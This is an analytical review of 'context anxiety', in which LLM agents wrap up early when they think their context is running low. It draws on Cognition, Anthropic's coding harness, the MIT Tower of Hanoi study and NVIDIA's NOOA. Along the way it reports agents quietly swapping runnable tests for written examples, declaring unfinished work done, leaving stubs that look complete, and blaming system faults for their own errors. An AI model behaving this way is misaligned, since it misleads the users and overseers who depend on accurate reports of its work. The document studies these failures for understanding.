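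Cognition later gave a very different account of a newer model, Claude Fable 5. In *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic customer story from July 2026, Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, says earlier agents could stay on a task for a few minutes, or perhaps an hour. He says he asked Fable 5 to keep going until he woke up, and it worked for eight hours. The story is promotional, and Alberti doesn't mention context anxiety. Fable 5 also differs from Sonnet 4.5 in its training, has a larger context window and receives no running token counts, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the longer run.

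### A user's experiment with Sonnet 4.5

Research by Anthropic prompted one user to test how Sonnet 4.5 responds to a shortage of tokens. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes patterns in the model's network that correspond to emotion concepts and influence what it does. According to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, one of these patterns, which the researchers labelled "desperate", became active when the model recognised that it had used much of its token budget. The model then wrote that it needed to be efficient and went on with the remaining tasks. The label doesn't imply that the model felt anything.

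*Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* is based on 250 API calls. The five tasks were to fix bugs, rename functions across 13 files, answer questions from eight documents, plan and write a function, and write three functions from a specification. Each task was run five or ten times under each condition.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The prompt claims that about 500 tokens remain, but nothing enforces this | Every run correct; plans 35% shorter relative to the code |
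| About 150,000 tokens of unrelated text come first | No loss of correctness |
| 15 or 25 earlier exchanges come first | Four tasks always correct; the specification task correct in 10% of runs after 15 exchanges and in none after 25 |
| The API cuts the reply at 250 tokens without warning | 56% correct; 82% cut off before the end |

In these tests, a false token shortage didn't make the model leave work unfinished. It did plan less, but the prompt also told it to "be efficient", which may fully explain the shorter plans. The model still completed its tasks with unrelated text filling three quarters of a 200,000-token window. Because the tests involved no tool calls, the API would have given the model the size of its window but no running count. The results are therefore weak evidence about an agent that sees its remaining count fall for an hour.

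The failures after earlier exchanges look more like what Cognition saw. The model replaced runnable test cases with written examples without mentioning the change. But those exchanges were ready-made questions and answers about coding, so the model may have just continued in their style. The author's summary is that pressure silently degrades Claude's work 20 to 44% of the time. The 44% comes from the 250-token limit, which the model couldn't have known about, so it can't be a reaction to a perceived shortage.

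### Other developers' models

Users of other companies' models also complain of agents that stop early, but they rarely connect this with the model's estimate of its remaining context. The developer in *Growing code* comes close to making that connection. He found that Codex and Sonnet 4.5 both sometimes hit limits and undid all their work, and occasionally forgot to do the work at all. He also found them good at picking up where they had left off, and came to regard the limit as a minor irritation.

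In *Cursor Fails to work once 80% Context is passed*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that once the context was more than 80% full, the agent announced what it would do next and then stopped without doing it. It also blamed system-level problems for obvious errors in its own code. The threshold suggests a link with the context window, but context rot could also make an agent miss obvious errors. An agent that was saving room would probably summarise or simplify its work.

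*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes the OpenAI Codex team's investigation of complaints about its agent. An early theme in the feedback was compaction. Losing details in compaction can leave work unfinished, as stopping early can, but the harness causes that loss, not the model's estimate of how much context it has left. Devoto and colleagues provide better evidence that other developers' models act too early, because they measured how early Kimi and DeepSeek models chose to compact their own history.

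Agents also often stop early when a lack of context space doesn't seem to be the cause. In *GPT-5-Codex is hesitant and stops*, a Cursor user complains that OpenAI's model kept pausing for instructions during a simple change to an iPhone app. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, recorded 354 failures in which an agent declared a task finished too soon. GPT-5.4 mini accounted for 130 of them and GPT-5.5 for 105, compared with 28 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In many cases the agent never opened one of the apps it needed and considered the task done after using the others. Such an agent would stop at the same point even with an empty context window, because it has misjudged what the task requires.

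## Anthropic's coding harness: why summaries did not help and fresh starts did

Anthropic saw the same behaviour when it tried to get Claude to build complete web applications unsupervised. Its harness ran on Sonnet 4.5 and gave each stretch of work to a fresh agent. Anthropic explained in 2026 that Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety was so strong that compaction alone couldn't sustain good performance on long tasks, which made these context resets essential to the harness.

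Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), which first described the harness, gave other reasons for the design and didn't mention context anxiety. The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context in the middle of a feature, which left the next session with half-written, undocumented code. Later in a project, a new agent would see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job done.

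Running out of context halfway through a feature is nearly the opposite of stopping early to save room. The same model could do both, since Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 use its window freely at first and grow cautious later. Anthropic later wrote that it had found context anxiety in earlier testing and added resets to address it, but it didn't report those observations in the November post.

### One job, two procedures

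Anthropic's example is a clone of claude.ai, its chat website. In the first session, an "initializer" agent expands a short request into a file listing more than 200 features, such as a button that opens a new chat. Each entry includes steps for testing the feature and is initially marked as failing. The agent also creates a file for progress notes, writes a script that starts the application, and makes a first commit in Git, which records the history of a project's files.

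Suppose that a later agent has finished the new-chat button and that more than 100 features remain. A harness that relies on compaction would continue like this:

1. The agent starts the next feature in the same session, and the history keeps growing until it reaches the harness's threshold.
2. The model summarises the history, including its design decisions, unresolved bugs and pending tasks.
3. The harness replaces the old messages with the summary.
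4. The agent carries on from the summary, possibly in the middle of a feature, until the history reaches the threshold again.

With resets, the agent finishes one feature and hands over:

1. The agent tests the button in a browser as a user would, marks the feature as passing, commits the code and updates the progress notes.
2. The harness clears the window and starts a new agent with the standard coding prompt.
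3. The new agent checks which directory it is in, reads the notes, the Git history and the feature list, and picks the most important unfinished feature.
4. It starts the application and checks that a user can still open a chat, send a message and get a reply. If something is broken, it repairs that first.
5. It builds the feature it picked and hands over in the same way.

In the prompt, Anthropic tells coding agents to change only the pass marks in the feature list and strongly warns them against deleting or rewriting tests. An agent inclined to finish early therefore could not shrink the job without disobeying an explicit instruction. Anthropic also stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite it than an ordinary text document.

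### What resets cost

According to Anthropic, resets complicate coordination, use extra tokens and add delay. They can also introduce bugs if the handoff notes omit the reason for an odd piece of code, because the next agent may "fix" that code and break something else.

The tokens used to start each session add up because sessions are short. PyPI's *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*, a third-party package built on the same two-agent design, uses Sonnet 4.5 by default and warns that each coding session can take 5 to 15 minutes. If each entry in the feature list takes up 80 tokens (an assumed figure), reading 200 entries takes 16,000 tokens. Over 200 sessions, reading the list alone takes 3.2 million tokens. Short sessions also save tokens, because the harness resends less history at every turn. Anthropic doesn't give figures for either effect.

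Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a different problem with compaction. The decision about what to keep is irreversible, and it is hard to know which details a later step will need. Managed Agents, the company's hosted service for long-running agents, stores the full record of a session outside the context window so that the agent can retrieve earlier events. A similar record would make a poor summary or handoff less damaging, though it wouldn't by itself stop a model from wrapping up early.

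### Why compaction might leave the behaviour in place

Anthropic's brief explanation is that compaction "doesn't give the agent a clean slate", so context anxiety can persist. But the model has no memory between calls. The "same agent" after a compaction and the "fresh agent" after a reset are the same model reading a new, shorter text. Anthropic notes that its initializer and coding agents had the same system prompt and tools and differed only in their first user prompt. A reset must therefore work because of what the model reads afterwards or when the harness performs the reset.

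The token count alone doesn't explain why resets helped and compaction didn't. Compaction frees most of the window, and the next notice shows this. If Sonnet 4.5 had reacted only to the latest count, it should have returned to normal after each compaction, much as it did after a reset. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference further, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

Compaction may come too late. Suppose the model starts cutting corners when 60,000 of its 200,000 tokens remain, and the harness compacts when 30,000 remain. The model would then cut corners for the last 30,000 tokens before every compaction, even if it worked normally afterwards. An agent that builds one feature and hands over after 70,000 tokens would stop before the problem began. If this is why compaction did not help, compacting earlier should help as much as a reset.

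The summary may also make the project look nearly finished. It might, for example, list 90 finished features and a few remaining bugs, and it may repeat the model's earlier remarks about running short of room. Anthropic's November post offers some support for this idea. The agents that declared the claude.ai clone finished had only just started, so their context windows were nearly empty. They stopped because the project looked advanced, not because they were short of room. Fresh starts alone therefore didn't prevent early stopping, and Anthropic used the feature list to address it.

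A third possibility is that the summary understates the remaining work. If the model is already wrapping up when it writes the summary, it may leave out a feature it has decided to skip, or record a shortcut as finished work. After compaction, it would continue from this reduced plan with no sign that anything was missing. Anthropic's harness writes the feature list in the first session and keeps it outside the context window, so a summary can't shorten it. If this explanation is right, the list might matter more than the reset, and compaction with such a list might be enough.

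Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a fresh agent the compaction summary as its handoff. If the agent still rushed, the wording of the summary would be a likely cause. They could also hold the feature list and session length fixed and vary only whether the agent continues from a summary or from files. Anthropic reports neither test, and its harness combined fresh windows with small tasks, a permanent list and browser tests, any of which could have reduced early stopping.

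### What happened with Opus 4.5

Anthropic then moved its harness work to Claude Opus 4.5, which it said "largely removed that behavior on its own". It dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. In its post about Managed Agents, Anthropic made a stronger claim, writing that with the same harness on Opus 4.5, "the behavior was gone" and the resets had become "dead weight".

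"Gone" is a stronger claim than "largely removed", which leaves room for occasional cases. Neither post gives rates for the behaviour in either model or reports a controlled comparison. Anthropic has been more specific about other simplifications. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

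The posts also leave it unclear what else changed. The continuous sessions ran in a new harness, where a planner wrote the specification and a separate evaluator tried out the application. The builder and evaluator agreed on criteria before each stage of work, 27 of them for one stage of a game-making program. The evaluator sent back work that fell short, so a builder that stopped early would have had to continue. The finished application could therefore look complete even if the builder still tended to stop early. The Managed Agents post describes a cleaner change, with a new model in the same harness. But if the resets were still on, they would have kept the windows short and could have hidden early stopping in Opus 4.5.

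In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that compaction wasn't enough even for Opus 4.5 if the agent had only a one-line request for a claude.ai clone. This is compatible with the later success, because Opus 4.5 may have had no context anxiety but still needed a person or another agent to define the job and check the result.

Anthropic gave the same short request for a game-making program to a single Opus 4.5 agent and to the full harness, which cost more than 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked finished, but the characters in the game didn't respond to any input. The harness produced a playable game, although a wall too high to jump blocked the way. The comparison tests the planner and evaluator, not the resets. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the single agent was short of context space, so Opus 4.5 could leave work unfinished for other reasons.

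Fresh windows may also have remained useful for other reasons. *Official Claude Prompting*, by prosperinai, quotes a version of Anthropic's advice on fresh windows that refers to "Claude 4.5 models" in general, including Opus 4.5.

### A better model or a missing countdown

Training may not be the only reason Opus 4.5 behaved better, because it probably wasn't shown the running token count that Sonnet 4.5 received. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent on whether Opus 4.5 received the count, and the harness posts don't mention the token-count notices.

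If Opus 4.5 received no notices, the published reports cover only two of the four combinations needed to separate the two explanations:

| Model | With the running count | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Strong context anxiety | No published test |
| Opus 4.5 | No published test | Behaviour "largely removed" or "gone" |

Running Sonnet 4.5 without the token count would be the most direct test. If it stopped rushing, the count would be a large part of the cause. Only Anthropic could run this test, because the API adds the token-count notices automatically. Outside developers could instead add imitation notices to Opus 4.5's tool results. If Opus 4.5 then began to wrap up early, a change in training alone couldn't explain why the behaviour had disappeared. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model that hasn't been trained to use the notices might ignore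 them. Anthropic said it had trained Claude to do so when it introduced the feature with Sonnet 4.5.

Cognition's success with the larger window is some evidence that the countdown affects the model, if Devin's requests included the notices. Anthropic's experience with compaction is partial evidence against this, because a higher count afterwards wasn't enough to make Sonnet 4.5 reliable. The countdown could still explain both results if the model rushed before each compaction, when the count was low, since Cognition's setup never let the count fall below 800,000.

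Prabaker and Wilson (2026) presented the harness work for Anthropic's Applied AI team in a conference talk, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. Prabaker attributed context anxiety to Opus 4.5 and said it had disappeared with Opus 4.6. The published write-up of the talk notes that this conflicts with Anthropic's own post. If Prabaker was right, the behaviour occurred in a model that probably had no countdown and disappeared in another that had none. The countdown notices then couldn't explain the change, though Opus 4.6's larger context window still might.

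Prabaker more likely merged two rounds of simplification. Anthropic's post describes dropping resets with Opus 4.5 and the division into stages with Opus 4.6, and the Managed Agents post also says the behavior disappeared with Opus 4.5. Two written accounts are stronger evidence than one remark in a talk. Still, "largely removed" means some cases may have remained, and Prabaker may have been remembering those.

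### Early stopping in later models

With Opus 4.6, the builder worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program without the job being divided into stages. The full run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and that the recording button switched on and off without recording anything. Anthropic concluded that the builder was still liable to miss details or leave features as stubs (placeholders that look complete but do nothing), but didn't attribute this to context anxiety.

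By November 2026, Anthropic was again treating unfinished work as something developers should address in their prompts. The overview in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "finishing long tasks" among the topics on which Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 differ from earlier models, and "early stopping in long agent prompts" for Claude Haiku 5.5. These topic headings give no rates or causes, and the one for Fable doesn't indicate whether the newer models finish long tasks more or less often. The wording for Haiku suggests a problem with long instructions rather than a context window that fills up during the work.

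According to Anthropic's documentation from the same month, none of these three models receives the running count. Early stopping in them therefore can't be a reaction to that count, though a harness could still show them its own. The Haiku models complicate the view that the running count causes early stopping in general. Haiku 4.5 receives it and Haiku 5.5 doesn't, yet Anthropic lists early stopping among the ways the newer model differs from the older one.

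## The Tower of Hanoi study: giving up on puzzles that would have fitted

A model can also give up when its context window is almost empty, if it expects its answer to be too long. Igbinedion and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied this in a paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They took the name "context anxiety" from Cognition but measured something quite different from Devin's early stopping. Each run was a single request to solve a puzzle, with no tools or earlier conversation to fill the window. The limit that applied was the output limit, the most tokens a model can write in one reply.

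The study is therefore about whether models misjudge how many tokens a task needs. The prompt didn't tell the models how many tokens they could use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the size of its context window, which was about three times its output limit, but it would not have seen a running token count, because there were no tool calls.

### The puzzle and the room it takes

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with n disks of different sizes stacked on one of them, the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the solver moves the n − 1 disks above it to the spare peg. The solver then moves the largest disk across and puts the other n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

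M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1.

Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer but leaves the method unchanged, so researchers can calculate exactly how many moves a full answer needs. Igbinedion and colleagues told the models to write their reasoning and then every move on its own line, in the form "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C". They estimate that each line takes about 25 tokens for Claude models and 13 for the others, which split text differently. Multiplying by the number of moves gives the length of the answer without the reasoning.

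| Disks | Moves | Answer in tokens, Claude models | Answer in tokens, other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 3,175 | 1,651 |
| 8 | 255 | 6,375 | 3,315 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 25,575 | 13,299 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 102,375 | 53,235 |

A 7-disk answer takes up 5% of the 64,000 tokens that the Claude models could write, but a 12-disk answer would need far more than that limit.

### Six models and a judge

The test set had 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes, from 2 to 8 disks plus 10 and 12. The researchers varied the peg labels to make memorised answers less useful. They gave all 270 puzzles to six models, and 1,585 of the 1,620 runs remained after API errors.

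Another language model then judged the reasoning in each run, counting remarks that the full answer would be too long, impractical or infeasible to write out. In this report, a "flagged" run is one where the judge found at least one such remark. Igbinedion and colleagues classed a failure as "anxiety-driven" if the model gave up while claiming it had too little room, and as "capability-driven" if it tried and got the answer wrong.

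| Model | Output limit (tokens) | Average accuracy | Share of failures classed as anxiety-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64,000 | 68% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60,000 | 64% | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60,000 | 66% | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 128,000 | 74% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64,000 | 72% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65,536 | 61% | 5.1% |

Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 gave up on nearly all of the hardest puzzles. But how often a model gave up did not reliably predict its accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest share of anxiety-driven failures and also solved the fewest puzzles.

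Judging by its accuracy, Sonnet 4.5, the model Cognition had complained about, had only about 8 anxiety-driven failures out of 75. The puzzle requests were short and had no history, so this result fits the idea that a long history or a falling token count made the model rush in Devin. However, a coding job differs from a puzzle in many other ways.

The classification depends heavily on the judge, which was told to look for remarks about length, not to check whether the model then stopped. A model that wrote "this will be a very long list", attempted every move and made one mistake could count as having given up. Among wrong answers, flagged runs also used more tokens than unflagged ones, which suggests that many flagged runs weren't short. This may be because they had larger puzzles, but early abandonment alone would have made them shorter.

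The paper describes averaging the scores of a panel of judges, but according to an appendix, the main results came from a single judge. As a check, the researchers had the six tested models judge the traces too, and any two of them agreed 77.9% of the time. Three people also labelled 50 traces. Their agreement with each other was 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the panel's agreement with their consensus was 0.42. The panel flagged 21.2% of the traces that the people considered free of such remarks and missed 20% of those they thought had them.

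At that error rate, the smallest shares in the table could all be false alarms. Gemini's 5.1% is five or six failures. False alarms alone can't explain the large shares for Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, but the human annotators agreed only moderately, which suggests that even careful readers disagree about what counts.

### Accuracy and length

Harder puzzles produce both more failures and more remarks about length, so a simple comparison of flagged and unflagged runs would be misleading. Igbinedion and colleagues therefore fitted a fixed-effects regression, which adjusts for the model and the number of disks:

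Y_idm = α + β₁C_idm + μ_m + γ_d + ε_idm

Y is 1 if model m solved puzzle i with d disks, and 0 if it didn't. C is 1 if the judge flagged the run. α is the baseline, μ_m accounts for some models being better overall, γ_d accounts for some sizes being harder for every model, and ε is the remaining variation. The number of interest, β₁, is the difference in accuracy between flagged and unflagged runs after those adjustments.

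Suppose one model attempts 30 puzzles with 8 disks. The judge flags 10 runs, of which 3 are correct. Of the 20 unflagged runs, 9 are correct. The accuracies are 30% and 45%, so β₁ for these invented runs would be −0.15. The regression combines such comparisons across all six models and nine sizes.

In the real data, β₁ was −0.153, with a standard error of 0.026. Flagged runs were thus 15.3 percentage points less accurate, with a range of roughly 10 to 20 points from sampling uncertainty. In a second regression, on the 1,007 correct answers, flagged answers were 2,323 tokens longer, a 54% increase by the researchers' figures.

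They interpret both results as harm caused by worry about running out of room. But the data are observational, because nobody made the models expect a shortage in some runs and not in others. A model that loses track of the disks halfway through its reasoning may start to remark on how long the job is and also get the answer wrong, in which case the remark would be a symptom of the difficulty. The adjustments don't rule this out, because the same model can lose track in one run and not in the next with the same number of disks.

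The adjustments are also rather coarse. They assume that an extra disk lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, but o4-mini's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash was zero at 2 disks, 39 points at 8 and 4 points at 12. If a model's accuracy is lowest and its complaints most frequent at the same puzzle sizes, β₁ will partly reflect that pattern.

The extra length could also be a cause of the flags rather than a result of worry. Correct answers to puzzles of the same size list about the same number of moves, so most of the extra tokens are probably reasoning. Longer reasoning gives a judge more text in which to find a remark about length.

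The researchers also asked the models for the shortest route across grids with blocked cells, from 5 × 5 to 12 × 12. Flagged runs were again less accurate, but their correct answers were shorter than those in unflagged runs. The paper describes this as mirroring the Tower of Hanoi results, but the two puzzles match only on accuracy and differ on length.

The grid puzzles are the clearer case of unfounded concern about length. The researchers estimate nearly 7,000 tokens for the largest grid by assuming the model redraws the grid at every step. But their prompt requires only lines such as "Move UP", so the 24 moves would fit in a couple of hundred tokens. A model that thinks this answer is too long to write is wrong, unless the judge misread its response.

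### Would the answers have fitted?

Igbinedion and colleagues write that all their puzzles stayed within the models' limits. Their own estimates contradict this for the Claude models at 12 disks, where the answer needs about 102,000 tokens and the limit was 64,000. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking could fit the answer, which needed about 53,000 of their 60,000 tokens. If the limit also covered their reasoning, they had fewer than 7,000 tokens left to work out 4,095 moves. A Claude model that wrote "this will not fit" was therefore right, and the other two models had reasonable grounds for saying so.

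The estimate for Claude may be too high. In the accuracy table, Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the 12-disk puzzles, which it couldn't have done if every full answer exceeded its limit. At 15 tokens a move, the answer would just fit. But 2% of 30 runs is less than one run, so the table may contain an error.

These puzzles matter a good deal to the headline figures. Sonnet 3.7 failed about 86 puzzles, and the study classed about 63 of those failures as anxiety-driven. It failed all 30 puzzles with 12 disks, mostly by giving up, so almost half of its anxiety-driven failures may come from the one size at which the answer probably didn't fit. Leaving out that size entirely, at least 33 of its remaining 56 failures still count as anxiety-driven. For DeepSeek-R1 the same calculation leaves about 35 of 68. (These counts are approximate, because they come from rounded accuracies.)

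Puzzles with 10 or fewer disks needed at most 26,000 tokens to answer, well under half of any model's output limit. If a model said it would run out of room on one of these puzzles, it was wrong. The output limit therefore explains some of the giving up, but not most of it. The models may have given up for a reason other than a lack of room.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Researchers had already argued about this in 2025, over the same puzzle. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle of increasing size. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to reason less, though they were mostly well below their output limits (64,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1). The Apple researchers concluded that the models' ability to reason had a fundamental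 limit.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), a reply to the study, blamed the models' failures on output limits. Lawsen listed Claude Opus as a co-author. The reply quoted a model that had written part of a solution and then added, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." It also described asking several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. The models mostly succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, but there were too few trials to establish a firm success rate.

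The first version of the reply, dated 10 June 2025, wrongly assumed that the tokens needed grow with the square of the number of moves, which would leave room for only 7 or 8 disks. Apple's prompt requires one final list of moves, whose length grows in proportion to the number of moves. In a revision of 16 June, Opus and Lawsen counted about ten tokens a move, which leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. They accepted that the models had collapsed before reaching this limit, and suggested that models judge their own context length badly.

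Apple's prompt does require more text than the final list alone. The model is supposed to write out the complete list of moves whenever it explores a solution in its reasoning, so a model that obeys writes the list at least twice, once in its reasoning and again in its answer. At ten tokens a move, two copies take about 20,000 tokens for 10 disks. For 12 disks they take about 82,000, which is over the limit.

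Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move came early. With 8 disks, which take 255 moves, it typically came around move 40. With 10 disks, which take 1,023 moves, it came within the first 100 or so. Errors that early can't come from a reply being cut off at the limit. The researchers also dropped sizes above 12 disks from their Tower of Hanoi results.

A model might still make early errors because it expects to run out of room. The June 2025 post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* describes a rerun of the Apple test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 9 or more disks, the model wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand. It gave the correct algorithm, then wrote a wrong list of moves without reasoning through them. Such a list could easily go wrong within the first hundred moves, with most of the output limit unused.

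Another rerun, in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), allowed 30,000 tokens and found no truncated answers. The researchers concluded that token limits weren't the main constraint. That holds for the actual limit, but a model that shortens its answer because it expects to run out of tokens wouldn't reach the limit either, so the result doesn't show whether the model expected to run out. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also reports that token use fell once the puzzles were beyond a model's ability, and interprets this as the model implicitly recognizing that the task was infeasible.

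A model may call a puzzle infeasible for reasons other than the output limit. In *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Goedecke (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 the 10-disk puzzle. The model quickly wrote in its reasoning that "generating all those moves manually is impossible" and looked for a shortcut. Even on smaller puzzles, it first wrote that the work would be tedious. Goedecke concluded that the model was unwilling to work through so many steps. In the rerun described in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Claude Opus 4 declined the 10-disk puzzle as "extremely tedious and error prone".

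The second of those objections is reasonable. If a model gets each token right with a probability of 99.99%, it will write a 13,299-token answer without a mistake only about 26% of the time:

0.9999^13,299 ≈ 0.26

None of the six models in the MIT study did that well at 10 disks, where accuracy ranged from 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 22% for o4-mini. A model that gives the algorithm instead of listing every move may have an accurate estimate of its own reliability, whether or not the list would fit.

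The judge in the MIT study would probably have flagged most of these remarks, because its instructions cover answers that are "impractical" to write out as well as answers that exceed a limit. The anxiety-driven failures may therefore include cases where a model gave up because it expected to run out of room, because the task was tedious or because it expected to make mistakes. Igbinedion and colleagues could have separated these cases by telling the model its output limit and the length of a full answer and checking whether it still gave up, but they didn't try this. If the remarks come from a mistaken belief about how much room there is, correct figures should make them rarer.

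### Did the models misjudge the tokens needed?

The explanation that Igbinedion and colleagues favour is that models overestimate what an answer will take. To test it, they compared each model's estimate with the actual figure:

T = estimated tokens ÷ actual tokens

A ratio of 1 means the estimate was exact. To keep a few extreme estimates from dominating the averages, the researchers replaced the highest and lowest 1% of ratios with the values at those cut-offs. Estimates were about 24% too high in flagged runs and 19% too low in the others. For an answer of 3,175 tokens, that would mean estimates of about 3,940 and 2,570.

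The researchers asked for these estimates after the model had finished its answer. They gave the model its own solution and asked it to count the tokens, leaving out the reasoning. The estimates therefore measure how well the model can judge the length of a text in front of it, not how many tokens it expected to need when it decided whether to continue.

Giving up could also distort the ratio. Suppose a model accurately estimates the length of the full solution but writes only 50 moves, says that the pattern continues and stops. The actual figure is then the length of this fragment, so the ratio will be far above 1 only because the model gave up.

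Even if the 24% error is accepted as stated, it is too small to explain most of the failures. For Sonnet 3.7 at 10 disks, it would raise the estimate from 25,575 to about 31,700 tokens, half of what the model could write. At 7 or 8 disks the effect is negligible. The error matters only at 12 disks, where it raises the estimate for models outside the Claude family from about 53,000 to 66,000 tokens. That exceeds the limits of DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the original estimate was already close to those limits.

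A model would give up on a 10-disk puzzle for lack of room only if it made a much larger error in estimating the answer's length before starting, or believed its limit was much lower than it is. For example, Sonnet 3.7 would reject a 25,575-token answer if it thought it could write only 8,000 tokens, even if it judged the puzzle correctly. The models were never asked what they thought their limits were, so the study can't show whether they misjudged the puzzle or their limits.

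The comparison also mixes different models and puzzle sizes. Flagged runs were more common on large puzzles and in certain models, and either factor could affect how well a model counts tokens. The paper reports adjusting accuracy for both factors but doesn't report doing the same for the token ratio.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), by contrast, coding agents systematically underestimated their token use when they had to predict it before starting on 500 software problems. An agent that underestimates has no reason to give up for lack of room. It is more likely to run out partway through, as Anthropic's agents did when they tried to build a whole application at once.

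Coding tasks also lack the Tower of Hanoi's fixed answer length. Token use for the same task can differ by a factor of 30 between runs, according to Bai and colleagues, cited in *TokenCast* (2026). A coding agent therefore can't calculate in advance how many tokens it will need, as a puzzle solver can, and even a sensible forecast may be badly wrong. Misjudging a task is a plausible cause of early stopping in agents like Devin, but the puzzle evidence doesn't show how often it happens in such agents.

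### Training a model to keep going

The fine-tuning experiment comes closer to a causal test because the researchers changed the model's training. Igbinedion and colleagues collected solutions from several commercial models and from GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI. They kept only correct solutions in which a judge found no remark about length, then trained GPT-OSS-20B further on the reasoning in these solutions. They excluded the final lists of moves from the training signal so that the model would learn an approach instead of memorising answers.

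A control model was trained on the same number of correct solutions, but these were not filtered for remarks about length. In one test, the researchers trained only on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested on puzzles with 3, 5 and 7. They also tested the puzzle-trained model on the grid puzzles, which were not in its training data.

| Test puzzles | Before training | Filtered examples | All correct examples |
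|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| 7 × 7 grid | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |

The rate of detected anxiety fell from 0.28 to 0.12 at 5 disks and from 0.63 to 0.34 at 7 disks. Some drop was to be expected even if the model's decisions didn't change, because the judge looks for remarks about length and the training examples contained none. Accuracy is the better measure because a model can learn to leave out these remarks and still give up on puzzles.

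The gains in accuracy from filtered training are mostly small. The percentages match 30 puzzles per row, which would mean 25 correct answers instead of 23 at 5 disks, and 2 instead of 1 at 7 disks. Differences this small could easily be chance. On the 5 × 5 grids, correct answers clearly improved from 1 to 9, but the control model reached 7, so practice on correct solutions of any kind accounts for most of the transfer to grids.

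The control model's result at 5 disks is harder to dismiss. The model solved 14 puzzles, compared with 23 before training and 25 for the model trained on filtered examples, so the choice of examples evidently mattered. But the filter may have removed more than remarks about length. Flagged correct solutions in the main study were 54% longer, so the filtered set probably contained shorter and tidier reasoning. A control that matched the two sets for length would show whether the remarks themselves caused the drop.

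At 7 disks the trained model gave up much less often but still failed 28 of 30 puzzles, so its earlier failures weren't due to a lack of persistence. Its wrong answers also became longer, with up to 38,000 tokens of reasoning for a puzzle whose full solution takes about 1,700.

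## NVIDIA's test of models that manage their own context

In November 2026, Devoto and colleagues reported that some models in a test at NVIDIA shortened their context long before they had to, even though they could see how full it was. They called this "context anxiety", a term taken from Igbinedion and colleagues. The models that acted early replaced part of their history with a summary and kept working rather than giving up on the task.

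### An agent that edits its own history

The agents ran in NOOA, an open-source harness from NVIDIA in which the model acts by writing Python code. NOOA records a session as a log of numbered events, such as a piece of code and its output. A function called "collapse" lets the model replace any stretch of events with its own summary. For example, it could replace events 3 to 17 with a note that it has explored the project and found the tests. The harness archives the originals, so the model can still retrieve event 9 in full.

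Devoto and colleagues compared two ways of using this harness. In the harness-driven version, NOOA summarised earlier history once the context reached 80% of its budget, and kept the initial instructions and the ten most recent events word for word. In the model-driven version, the model decided when to compact and what to replace. It had a live indicator of its context usage and an instruction to consider compacting only once usage reached 85%. The harness also warned it near the limit. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, the harness would compact at 102,400, and a model that followed its instruction would compact at 108,800 or later.

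The budgets ranged from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, and each was a hard limit on the size of a request. If a request was too long, the harness removed the oldest events and tried again. After three failures, the run counted as a wrong answer. If the indicator measured usage against this budget, it showed the true remaining context. Furgale, Klingler and colleagues (2026) explain in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* that NOOA can recompute live information before every call to the model. If the indicator works this way, it is up to date even right after a compaction.

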